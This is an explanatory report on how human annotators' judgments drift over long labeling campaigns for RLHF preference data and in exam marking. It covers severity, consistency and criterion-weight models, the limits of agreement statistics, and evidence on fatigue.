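# Drift in human annotator judgments over long labeling campaigns

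## What a preference label is, and the ways it can drift

Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in how the same person would judge the same item. Psychologists who code behavior call it coder drift or observer drift, and exam boards worry about it in their markers. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence because companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to compare or score the models' answers. These annotators, or raters, may do the work for weeks or months. Companies then train the next version of the model on their judgments, so drift in those judgments can change how the model behaves.

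A preference label records which of two model responses a rater preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the label is a record of a judgment made by a particular person under particular conditions, rather than a measurement of the two responses, and that those conditions may affect it.

Some training uses no preference labels because a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem, and the check can serve as the reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that human feedback may become less central for this reason, but note that safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend on it. Much of the best evidence on drift comes from exam marking and other human rating work, and may apply only partly to language models.

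### How a labeling campaign runs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train language models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters ranked the same outputs, the company combines their rankings, for example by majority rule. Third, it uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer and can score any response. Fourth, it adjusts the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses with higher scores. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels.

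The rater sees a prompt (the user's request, often with the preceding conversation) and two responses, and picks the better one. In many interfaces, the rater also indicates how much better it is. Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early days of Anthropic's model Claude that had no tie and so forced the rater to favor one response. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response.

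Labeling usually proceeds in batches. An early paper on the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), describes the cycle: collect labels on responses from the starting model, train the reward model on them, tune the policy against that reward model, then collect labels on responses from the tuned policy and repeat. The paper also reports trying a continuous version, in which each label was on responses from an up-to-date policy. One drawback was that some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time the worker was identified.

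These campaigns can be large. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, starting in January 2024, of a Meta chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters either read a finished conversation and judged the last response, or chatted with the character themselves and judged it turn by turn. They chose the more engaging of two responses, answered set questions about quality, or rewrote a weak response.

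When an outside vendor supplies the raters, the goals and methods tend to be unsettled in the early weeks. In the typical contract Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, they narrow during the first batches, and the buyer discards much of that early data. By the end of a campaign, one training set may combine labels made in different months by different people, who followed different instructions and judged responses from different versions of the model. The company has records of all those changes, but it has no record of drift unless it checks for it.

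### From choices to scores

Companies turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater picks y1 over y2 depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(y1 over y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Nie and colleagues, for instance, minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is large when the rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

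The formula also has no term for time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it is usually read as having a stable target, a fixed probability that people prefer y1 to y2 for a given prompt, with each label a noisy sample of it. On that reading, disagreement among raters averages out as labels accumulate. Ghafouri and colleagues set three conditions for treating labels this way: raters must have stable attitudes, they must share an understanding of what they are evaluating, and the interface must not distort their answers. They think that many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, plausibly meet all three. Lambert says more bluntly that preferences drift "during and after labeling", though the lecture includes no measurements of how much.

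### What counts as drift

In the strict sense, a rater has drifted if they would choose differently between the same two responses, under the same instructions, in, say, week ten than in week one. The change can be an improvement, as when a rater learns in week three to check the dates in an answer. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and describes it as labels that change over time. That description is too broad, because labels can also change for reasons unrelated to how anyone judges.

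Staff turnover can shift the average label even if no individual annotator's judgments change. Meta added raters during the *Llama 2* campaign, so its later batches came partly from new people.

Guidelines change as well. Nie and colleagues revised their questions for raters as the chatbot gained features and showed new faults. When version 12 began to overuse emojis, they adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data for later versions. If new guidelines tell raters to mark down emoji-heavy responses, raters who start doing so are following instructions.

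The items themselves change because each batch contains responses from a newer policy. In the *Llama 2* data, the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal, or could not decide between, rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share with a strong winner fell. Meta attributes this to improved models, which meant that raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses, though the chart alone could also suggest that raters were tired.

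Exam researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of examiners in practical clinical exams, notes that all three earlier studies of drift in that setting were observational. If scores rise during an exam, the examiners may have become more lenient, or the students may have performed better.

A change in the mix of items may cause drift, though it is not itself drift. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two researchers label uses of the phrase "rather than" in academic papers as annoying or legitimate. Their second batch consisted mostly of recent papers, in which they expected more annoying uses, but they kept some papers from 2019 in it because the share of a category in a sample can change how readily people apply the label.

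That leaves random error, where people give different answers on different days without moving in any particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, who scored the same stock reply to a hello at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The case is extreme, because it comes from 44 repeats they selected because the scores differed by 15 points or more.

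*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of the usual rate, though for text not written by a chatbot. The researchers had 16 crowd workers complete four labeling tasks, including spotting offensive language, and repeat them two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary items is probably higher. The repeat rate alone doesn't show whether the labels drifted, because the changes may have run equally in both directions and left the totals the same.

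In a real campaign, these causes occur together. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on labels up to a batch dated November 18, 2024, and tested it on the next batch, dated December 29. For finished conversations, it predicted the raters' choices 61.9% of the time. Adding the December labels to its training data raised this to 74.2%. The gap may reflect other differences between the batches, such as newer responses, newer user traffic and small changes to the guidelines, so it is not a measure of drift.

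There is some evidence here against a large reversal in what raters wanted. The December reward model did as well on the September batch as the September model had (74.2% versus 72.5%). If raters' preferences had reversed since September, a single set of scores would have had trouble fitting both the old and new preferences, at least where the responses were of similar kinds. Nie and colleagues attribute the consistency to changing their guidelines as little as possible.

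Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained strain on raters shifts their preferences. They would consider the hypothesis weakened if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rubric changes. They have proposed this test but have no results from it yet.

### Severity, consistency and criterion weights

Three things can change in a rater, and a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula keeps them apart. Let f(y) be a list of numbers that describe a response y, such as its accuracy, its length or its warmth. Nie and colleagues track some quantities of this sort, for example the number of emojis, under the name of artifact features. Let w_t be the rater's criterion weights at time t, that is, how much each feature counts in the judgment. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the total is w_t·f(y). Let b_t be the rater's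 severity, meaning how low the scores run overall, whatever the item. The rater's score for the response at time t is then:

score = w_t·f(y) − b_t

For a choice between two responses the model needs one more quantity, the rater's consistency a_t, which is how reliably the judgments follow real differences between items:

P(y1 over y2) = σ(a_t·w_t·[f(y1) − f(y2)])

Severity drops out of the second formula. The rater compares w_t·f(y1) − b_t with w_t·f(y2) − b_t, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the b_t terms. A rater who has become harsher about everything lowers both scores by the same amount and so picks the same response as before, however large the change in severity. This is an advantage of side-by-side comparison over scoring.

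Changes in consistency, a_t, and changes in criterion weights do not cancel. As a_t falls toward zero, every choice moves closer to a coin flip and the labels carry less information, but the response more likely to win stays the same as long as a_t is above zero. A change in the criterion weights can make the other response more likely to win.

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 on substance but worse by 1 on style. Substance has a weight of 1, style has a weight of 0.2, and the rater's consistency, a_t, is 1. The gap in A's favor is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the rater chooses A with a probability of 57.4%. Some weeks later, the style weight has risen to 0.6. The gap is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the probability of choosing A is 47.5%. If all the raters have changed in this way and enough of them vote, the majority label flips from A to B, even though the responses are the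 same and the raters are no less consistent. If the raters' consistency had halved instead, with the style weight still at 0.2, the probability would have fallen to 53.7% and A would have kept its majority.

The model is a simplification. Doubling a_t has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling every weight, so separating them requires a convention. In the example, the weight on substance stays at 1, and a_t absorbs any change that affects all the features alike. Pairs that are closer in quality also produce the same pattern as lower consistency, since both shrink the number inside σ. The growing share of near-ties in *Llama 2* could therefore be mistaken for fatigue, so detection designs depend on showing raters some of the same items again.

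Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a more general formula, in which a response's score can depend in any way on the rater's state. The formula here is less general so that we can ask which of three quantities has changed.

Severity still matters when raters judge one response at a time, as many do, for example when scoring an answer against a rubric or marking it safe or unsafe. The raters in *CharacterFlywheel* compared responses side by side, but Nie and colleagues also asked them whether a response was an unjustified refusal and whether it followed a repetitive template. A pass/fail label in effect records whether a score clears a threshold, so a change in b_t has the same effect as moving the threshold. Researchers who study exam marking commonly estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which is related to Bradley–Terry and gives each rater a severity term.

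Severity can also affect preference data when the pairs are built from separate scores. Lambert mentions one such dataset, UltraFeedback, which pairs high-rated responses with low-rated ones, though language models did the rating. If human raters scored one response in March and the other in June, the gap between the scores would include any change in the raters' severity between those months. Severity cancels out only when the same rater judges both responses at the same time.

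Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. These results suggest that a drift in severity of similar size would change many yes-or-no labels, although they come from comparing different people and so are not evidence of drift itself.

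### Why raters who drift together can still agree

Coyne names two main ways to validate labels. Designers can compare them with reference answers of their own, often called gold labels, or they can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how far different raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching labels. It flatters the raters, because two people who choose at random between two options will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

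κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of matching labels and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. To calculate it, divide the amount of disagreement the raters actually show by the amount that chance alone would produce, and subtract the result from 1. Alpha can be calculated with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits large campaigns, where no one labels every item.

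These numbers can fall even when the raters are judging exactly as before. If two raters each mark 95 of 100 responses safe and 5 unsafe, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so agreeing on 92 responses gives a kappa of only 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which measured agreement among language models acting as safety judges, reports raw percentages next to kappa and alpha because of this effect. In a long campaign, kappa might decline because the policy has improved and unsafe responses have become rare.

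Raters can drift in the same way without changing how often they agree, so agreement can fail to reveal drift. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses, with the left and right positions shuffled, and agree on 80. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.6. Three months later they label the same pairs again, and both reverse their earlier labels on the same 15 pairs. They still agree on the same 80 pairs, so kappa is still about 0.6 and doesn't show that their judgments have changed.

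Agreement can rise as the labels get worse. In the example with responses A and B, two raters with a style weight of 0.2 would agree about 51% of the time. If both weights rose to 2, a deliberately extreme value, both raters would usually pick B, and they would agree about 70% of the time. Style is often easier to see than substance, so raters who give it more weight may well appear more reliable as a group. Researchers who code behavior use the term "consensual drift" for a related process in which coders adjust their interpretations to match one another's.

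James distinguishes reliability from validity. High agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not that they are measuring the right thing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add a reason to expect shared drift in this industry, where many raters work for the same vendor, on the same schedule, with the same kind of material. If those conditions shift judgments, they may shift everyone's in the same direction, and agreement checks would not remove the bias. Nobody has yet measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgments move together in this way, so this remains a hypothesis.

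Intra-annotator agreement complements inter-annotator agreement by measuring how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Abercrombie and colleagues combine the two measures in a grid. They suggest that systematic errors or a change in values could explain cases where raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. Shared drift would belong in this cell of the grid. The researchers did not expect many such cases, but 9% of the items in their experiment fell into it.

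Comparing a rater's labels with their own earlier ones cannot reveal an error that was there from the start. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who has always taken "helpful" to mean "informative". That person may label very consistently, and only an outside standard, such as a gold label, would reveal the misreading. Repeat labels are still the most direct evidence of change, but researchers seldom collect them. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement.

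## Raters becoming stricter or more lenient

Severity drift is a change over time in how strictly a single rater marks. For example, a rater who would have given an essay a 4 in March gives the same essay a 3 in June, or the other way round. This is distinct from stable differences between raters, where some may be consistently harsher than others.

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, a doctoral thesis by Park (2011), describes a study by Lunz, Wright and Linacre (1990) of a medical certification exam in which 18 raters scored the work of 217 examinees on 15 tissue slides. Some raters were significantly stricter than others, but each stayed about as strict from slide to slide. An exam board can correct for a stable difference like this, for example by adding half a point to the scores of a rater who always marks half a point low. But if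 a rater's severity changes over time, a correction calculated in week one may be wrong by week ten.

Rater severity can change over minutes or over years. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980), an analysis of writing tests, defined "rater drift" as a rater's progressive departure, within one scoring session, from criteria the raters had previously shared. It used "scale instability" for differences in how raters applied the criteria from one session to another. Later researchers did not keep to these terms. Park, for example, uses "rater drift" for changes between test administrations, which is closer to Quellmalz's "scale instability". This report uses "drift" for both.

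Whether raters drift within a session or over months affects what an organizer can do about it. If raters get harsher during each session but return to their usual standard the next morning, the organizer can shuffle the items so that no group always comes last. If they get harsher from one month to the next, shuffling within a session doesn't help, and scores from March and June are on different scales.

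The studies described below come from exams and classroom observation, and none of them used responses from language models.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work. It gives the odds that a rater awards a score of k rather than the next score down, k − 1. In the version set out by Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, with the notation slightly changed, the formula is:

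log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = 1.7 × (θ_j − δ_i − b_r − d_k)

Here θ_j is the ability of examinee j, δ_i is the difficulty of task i, and b_r is the severity of rater r. The step term d_k is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. It is included because on many scales the move from 4 to 5 is harder than the move from 2 to 3. The 1.7 is a scaling constant and doesn't affect the argument.

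All the terms in the bracket are on the same scale, so a rater who is 0.5 stricter has the same effect on a score as a task that is 0.5 harder or an examinee who is 0.5 weaker.

The model resembles the scoring formula in the previous section, with ability minus difficulty in place of the weighted features of a response. But it has no term for a rater's consistency and treats every rater as equally good at telling strong work from weak. Researchers check consistency separately with fit statistics, which compare a rater's scores with those the model predicts.

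The model can separate rater severity from essay quality only if the raters' work overlaps. Suppose rater A marks essays 1 to 50, rater B marks essays 51 to 100, and B's scores are lower. B may be stricter, or the second fifty essays may be worse, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. If both raters also mark some of the same essays, the difference in their severity can be estimated from the gap between their scores on those essays. Organizers of large exams usually create this overlap by giving each essay to two or three raters in changing combinations.

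The basic model gives each rater one fixed severity, b_r. Researchers have added time to it in several ways. The simplest adds a term b_t for the average severity of all raters at time t, which might be an hour, a day or a session. This term shows whether the group as a whole has become harsher, but the average may not change if half the raters become harsher and half become more lenient. A more detailed version replaces b_r with b_rt, a separate severity for each rater at each time. This shows individual drift but requires estimating many more quantities from the same scores.

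The detailed version also ignores something researchers know about raters, which is that their severity on Tuesday is usually close to their severity on Monday. Uto builds this in:

b_rt ~ N(b_r,t−1, σ_r)

A rater's severity at each time is drawn from a normal distribution centered on that rater's severity at the previous time, with standard deviation σ_r. Scores from neighboring days therefore help to estimate each day's severity. The rater's severity hardly changes from one day to the next if σ_r is close to zero, but it can change a great deal if σ_r is large.

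### Following one rater over four days

Uto tested the model on essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters scored every essay on a five-point scale over four days, marking a quarter of the essays each day in a different random order for each rater. If all the raters had marked the same essays on the same day, a shift in the whole group's strictness would have looked much like a change in essay quality.

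Uto's Rater 6 became more lenient over the first three days. The table gives the rater's estimated severity and the average score the model predicts at that severity for an essay by a student of average ability. The predicted scores follow from Uto's formula and the rater's published step values.

| Day | Severity | Change from the day before | Predicted score for an average essay |
|---|---|---|---|
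| 1 | 0.44 | – | 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 2.92 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.07 | 3.01 |

Between the first day and the third, the same essay's score rises by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The three changes have a root-mean-square size of about 0.2. The model's estimate of σ_r for this rater is slightly higher, at 0.26, because three changes provide little data.

Rater 3 was the most lenient of the ten on the first day, with a severity of −0.94, and barely changed over the next three days (−0.97, −1.00 and −0.98). The σ_r was only 0.11. An exam board that looked for drift by checking only how far each rater stood from the group on the last day would suspect Rater 3, who had not drifted, and miss Rater 6, whose drift had ended close to the average.

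Stable differences between raters were also a larger problem than drift in these data. The strictest and most lenient of the ten raters were 1.38 apart on the first day, while the most any one rater moved over the four days was 0.58.

σ_r measures how much a rater's severity moves, and carries no information about the direction. Uto recruited five more raters and told them to misbehave in set ways. One, told to become stricter every day, went from −1.19 to 0.32 and had a σ_r of 0.67. Another, told to alternate between strict and lenient days, ended up about 0.5 from where they had started, with a σ_r of 0.72. The two values are nearly the same although one rater was heading somewhere and the other was not. Anyone who wants to know whether scores from the end of a campaign are comparable with scores from the beginning has to look at the daily severities themselves.

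The estimates are also less precise than they appear in the table. In simulations where Uto knew the true values, the typical error in a rater's severity at a given time was 0.17 when every rater marked every essay and 0.28 when only two raters marked each essay. Rater 6's change was not much larger than 0.28. With so few ratings, the results depended heavily on the analyst's prior assumption about how common drift was. A strong assumption of stability hid real changes, while a weak one made steady raters appear to drift. Linking each day's severity to the previous day's reduced the error in every setting. Without that link, the error with two raters per essay was 0.40 instead of 0.28.

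### Days and weeks of marking

Marking exercises that last a few days or weeks are closest in length to a single batch of labeling work. Park reports that Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who scored the work of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to each day. Severity differed significantly between raters, and individual raters' severity also differed significantly between days. Congdon and McQueen concluded that an exam board should re-estimate severity for each occasion.

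Myford (1991) also found statistically significant changes in severity among both experts and non-experts who rated dramatic performances over a month. Lunz and Stahl (1990) looked at essays and oral exams over three grading periods and found significant instability in two of them. With thousands of scores, even a small change can be statistically significant, so these results show that severity changes but not whether it changes enough to matter.

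The obvious remedy for rater drift is to tell raters about it. Hoskens and Wilson tried this in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), using an essay from the Golden State Examination, a California test for high school students. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the table leaders who supervised the raters. The table leaders interpreted the results and passed them on to the raters.

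The raters drifted toward the mean, with strict ones becoming more lenient and lenient ones stricter. The planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson attributed this to contamination, meaning that the feedback reached raters who were not supposed to receive it. So the convergence may have come from the feedback, from raters talking to one another, or from something else.

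Some apparent changes in rater severity may be due to chance error in the estimates. The raters who look most extreme in the first period are likely to have had errors that exaggerated how strict or lenient they were, so they will tend to look less extreme in the next period even if their standards have not changed. When a group of raters converges after a training session, some of the convergence may therefore be unrelated to the training.

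In an earlier attempt to reduce drift, which Park also reviews, Wilson and Case gave raters feedback on their severity every half day. This was feasible, and the raters could interpret the feedback, but significant drift remained and the effect varied between raters. Training has also had limited success. Lumley and McNamara (1995) studied raters of an English test for people in work on three occasions, two of which were training sessions, and differences in severity remained after both.

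### The same performance, seen early or late

All of these studies rely on a statistical model to separate changes in the raters from changes in the work, because raters seldom see the same work twice. The same problem arises in practical medical exams, where students move through a series of stations and examiners watch them perform tasks.

Three studies of such exams had different results. McLaughlin and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88% per station, which amounts to 8.8% over ten stations. Hope and Cameron found that scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups of students. Coetzee and Monteiro, who studied an exam for internationally trained nurses in Ontario, found no general trend. Scores declined at one of the twelve stations, but the decline seems to have come from a single track and possibly from a single examiner.

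*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, which reviews these three, used video to avoid the difficulty. At an exam for third-year students at Keele University in England, the researchers had filmed a few volunteers at each station. Examiners then scored these recordings on tablets between live students. Some examiners saw a given recording among their first eight performances, and others saw it later. Since the performance was identical, any difference between early and late scores had to come from the examiners.

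The recordings scored 19.9 on average when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. The scale ran from 6 to 27, so the gap of 1.3 points is 6.2% of its range. It is 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a small effect. But 23.7% of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a change of 1.3 points to alter the result.

This is the best evidence that examiners themselves change, but it is rather fragile. It is based on 157 scores by 38 examiners, who knew which performances were recordings. Across all the scores given during the exam, including those for live students, the researchers found a decline of 0.06 points with each additional performance, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They suspect that differences between live students hid a subtle effect, and they call their result somewhat tentative.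 They also point out that some examiners may have become stricter while others became more lenient, in which case the average would understate how much individual examiners changed.

The difference between early and late scores was small compared with the difference between examiners. The researchers estimated that individual examiners' average scores for the recordings ranged from 13.2 to 26.1, though the estimates at the extremes are imprecise. The scores for Uto's essays also depended more on who did the scoring than on when they did it.

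### Months and years

Exam boards often try out raters and keep the stable ones. McKinley and Boulet (2004) examined this practice over three months of a clinical skills test, adjusting for examinees' ability. According to Park, some raters drifted significantly even in a sample of stable raters, and those who had been fairly stable over days or weeks could still drift over longer periods.

Corrections for severity therefore go out of date, and calibrating raters only once, at the start, may not be enough. Harik and colleagues (2009) used estimates of each rater's severity to adjust scores in a clinical exam. The adjustment made scores more precise when the estimates were no more than a month or two old. When they were five or six months old, it was ineffective and could make the scores worse than leaving them unadjusted.

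The tendency to converge that Hoskens and Wilson saw is not universal either. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied ratings of lessons taught by 458 middle school teachers over two years. Raters' severity changed most during their first days of observing and kept changing for nearly two years. The researchers estimated that raters were further apart in severity at the end than at the beginning, while the quality of the teaching had changed little. Even so, these trends explained only a modest part of the variation in scores, less than the overall differences between raters did.

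The longest of these studies, *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou, 2020), covers the writing paper of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. It found that individual raters were not stable from one year to the next, so their past severity only weakly predicted their future severity. The group as a whole became steadier when the same people came back, but became unsettled again when many left and many newcomers arrived, which Lamprianou and colleagues call a "cultural shock". If they are right, staff turnover changes the mix of strict and lenient raters and may also make the group less predictable.

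Park's own data are more reassuring. In a teacher certification test, 32 raters scored essays at six or seven administrations, and most kept a steady level of severity. In a high school writing test, 18 raters worked over twelve months, and severity rose and fell noticeably for three of them. On average, though, the boundaries between scores moved by less than 0.005 a month, on a scale where neighboring boundaries are about 0.33 apart. Park included only raters who had worked at six or more administrations or months, and they may be steadier than raters who leave sooner.

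When drift is as small as it was in the high school data, its apparent direction can depend on the choice of model. Park fitted two types of model to the same scores. In one, the raters appeared to become slightly stricter about the lowest boundary over the year, and in the other they appeared to become more lenient.

### How much drift moves the results

A large American testing program provides the strongest evidence that severity drift can be harmless. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, followed three consecutive administrations of a test used in several states. They measured severity against responses that experts had already scored, so they could detect drift even if all the raters drifted together and still agreed with each other.

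The three researchers found drift, but not in a single direction. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter about short answers in English. For essays, they became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The accumulated drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on tests whose scales were between 432 and 582 points wide, according to *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from Measurement Incorporated, the testing company where all three work.

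That is tiny, probably in part because a student's total score combines many answers. If raters have become stricter about one kind of answer and more lenient about another, much of the change cancels in the sum. The program also checked its raters against expert scores throughout, so the drift it measured occurred under supervision.

Park simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays, with two raters per essay, and measured how often a statistical model recovered an essay's true category from their scores. When Park made some of the raters stricter, more lenient, or a mixture of the two, accuracy fell from 84% to 82% in each case. Changes in discrimination, which is roughly the raters' consistency, had a much larger effect. Raising the raters' average discrimination from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 62% to 84%.

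The comparison is uneven because Park doubled the average discrimination but shifted severity for most of the affected raters by only a quarter or a fifth of the distance between neighboring score boundaries. More importantly, Park refitted the statistical model after the change, which made it possible to correct for raters who had become stricter. Refitting cannot do the same for a rater who can no longer tell good essays from bad ones, because the scores no longer contain that information. The simulations support the claim that severity drift does little damage if someone keeps measuring and correcting for it, but they do not show how it affects uncorrected raw scores.

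### Scoring model outputs one at a time

These findings apply mainly to responses that raters score one at a time, such as on a five-point helpfulness scale or with a safe/unsafe label, because a rater's severity cancels out in side-by-side comparisons.

Drift of the size in these studies would distort labels most near a threshold. If a rater giving pass or fail labels became less severe by 0.46, as Rater 6 did between the first day and the third, a borderline response's chance of passing would rise from 50% to 69% under the Rasch formula. A good response's chance would rise from 95% to 98%, which hardly matters, but a bad response's chance would rise from 5% to 10%. If the label is "safe", the rater would be passing twice as many of the responses that should have failed.

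Exam researchers have found raters becoming stricter and raters becoming more lenient, sometimes within the same program. The direction of drift therefore can't be assumed in advance, even when raters are known to be tired, bored or experienced. A fixed correction, such as adding a little to every score from the later weeks, could easily make the scores less accurate.

Labeling campaigns also have trouble telling rater drift from model improvement, a problem most exams can avoid. Uto could give each rater the essays in random order because all the essays existed on the first day. In a typical campaign, each batch of responses comes from a newer version of the model, so raters always judge newer versions later. If the raters have become more lenient, the newer model will appear to have improved. Rater 6's growing leniency raised the score of an average essay by 0.4 points, and a developer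 who saw its chatbot's average rating rise by 0.4 on a five-point scale would probably take it as an improvement in the model.

The reassuring result from Palermo and colleagues may not apply to chatbot labeling. Test scores are steady partly because each total combines many answers, whereas a safety label can come from one judgment by one rater. Averaging over thousands of responses restores some of that stability, because drifts in opposite directions cancel out, but it does not remove a shift that all the raters share. If chatbot raters behave like the English examiners whom Lamprianou and colleagues studied, bringing in many new raters halfway through a campaign should also make a company's old estimates of rater severity less useful.

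Model developers can check for drift more easily than exam boards can, because old responses are easy to store and show again. A developer can mix some of them into each new batch and see whether raters now score them differently. Testing organizations do something similar when they have current raters rescore old papers, a method that Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) study in detail in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Harik and colleagues' results suggest that a developer that corrects for severity should repeat the check every month or two.

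## Fatigue, haste and loss of consistency

For training data, fatigue means a loss of consistency caused by the work (a fall in a_t in the formula for paired choices). Tired raters still value the same qualities in a response but detect them less reliably. Unlike a change in severity, this also affects side-by-side comparisons.

Tiredness within a session builds up over minutes or hours and fades with rest. Effort can also decline over weeks as raters learn how little care the job requires and settle at that level, which researchers call satisficing. A night's sleep does not reverse this decline. It can be hard to detect from response times alone, because practice also makes raters faster.

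Fatigue can also bias labels if tired raters fall back on a default. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites earlier work in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, presumably because a prescription is an easy way to end a visit.

Suppose a tired rater judges properly 70% of the time and otherwise picks a default answer. In side-by-side comparisons, the default might be the left-hand response. If the software shuffles the positions, a rater who would pick one response 80% of the time when fresh now picks it 71% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). The labels are noisier, but the rater still picks the same response more often. With safety labels, the default is probably "safe", so a rater who used to catch 90% of unsafe responses now catches 63% (0.7 × 90%). The extra errors are all unsafe responses labeled "safe", which makes the rater appear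 to have become more lenient.

### Signs of fatigue in the logs

Labeling software usually records the order and time of every label, which makes runs of identical labels easy to count. A rater who labels without paying attention produces long runs, but so does a set of items in which some labels are much more common than others. If items arrive in random order and label i makes up a share p_i of the total, the average run length is about 1 / (1 − Σp_i²). Three equally common labels give an average of 1.5. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give an average of 1.85, even if the rater is careful.

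Response times are also hard to interpret. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labeling, workers who took longer found slightly more of the correct labels (a correlation of 0.23), but the labels they gave were hardly more likely to be right (0.04). *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reading times went with lower agreement between raters in preference labeling of chatbot responses, probably because people take longer when they are unsure.

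Attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer, catch people who have stopped looking, but a tired rater can pass them and still miss a subtle error in a long response. A falling pass rate may also come from a change of staff. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) recruited crowd workers to find paraphrases in news interviews, and those who trained later took longer and passed fewer checks. The researchers could not explain the decline, but fatigue from the labeling work cannot be the cause because these were new recruits in training.

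### Three students and 3,565 tweets

The most detailed recent study of declining agreement in a labeling campaign is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), from South Africa. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled tweets in that language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements, and then labeled seven batches of 500 between March and May. People wrote the tweets, so the study bears only indirectly on judging model responses.

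Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell steeply from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means the share of matching labels dropped from about 94% to 68%. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so a shift in how common each label is does not distort it in the way described earlier for Cohen's kappa. Reporting only the figure for the whole campaign, 0.76, would have hidden the decline, since that counts as "excellent" by the usual convention.

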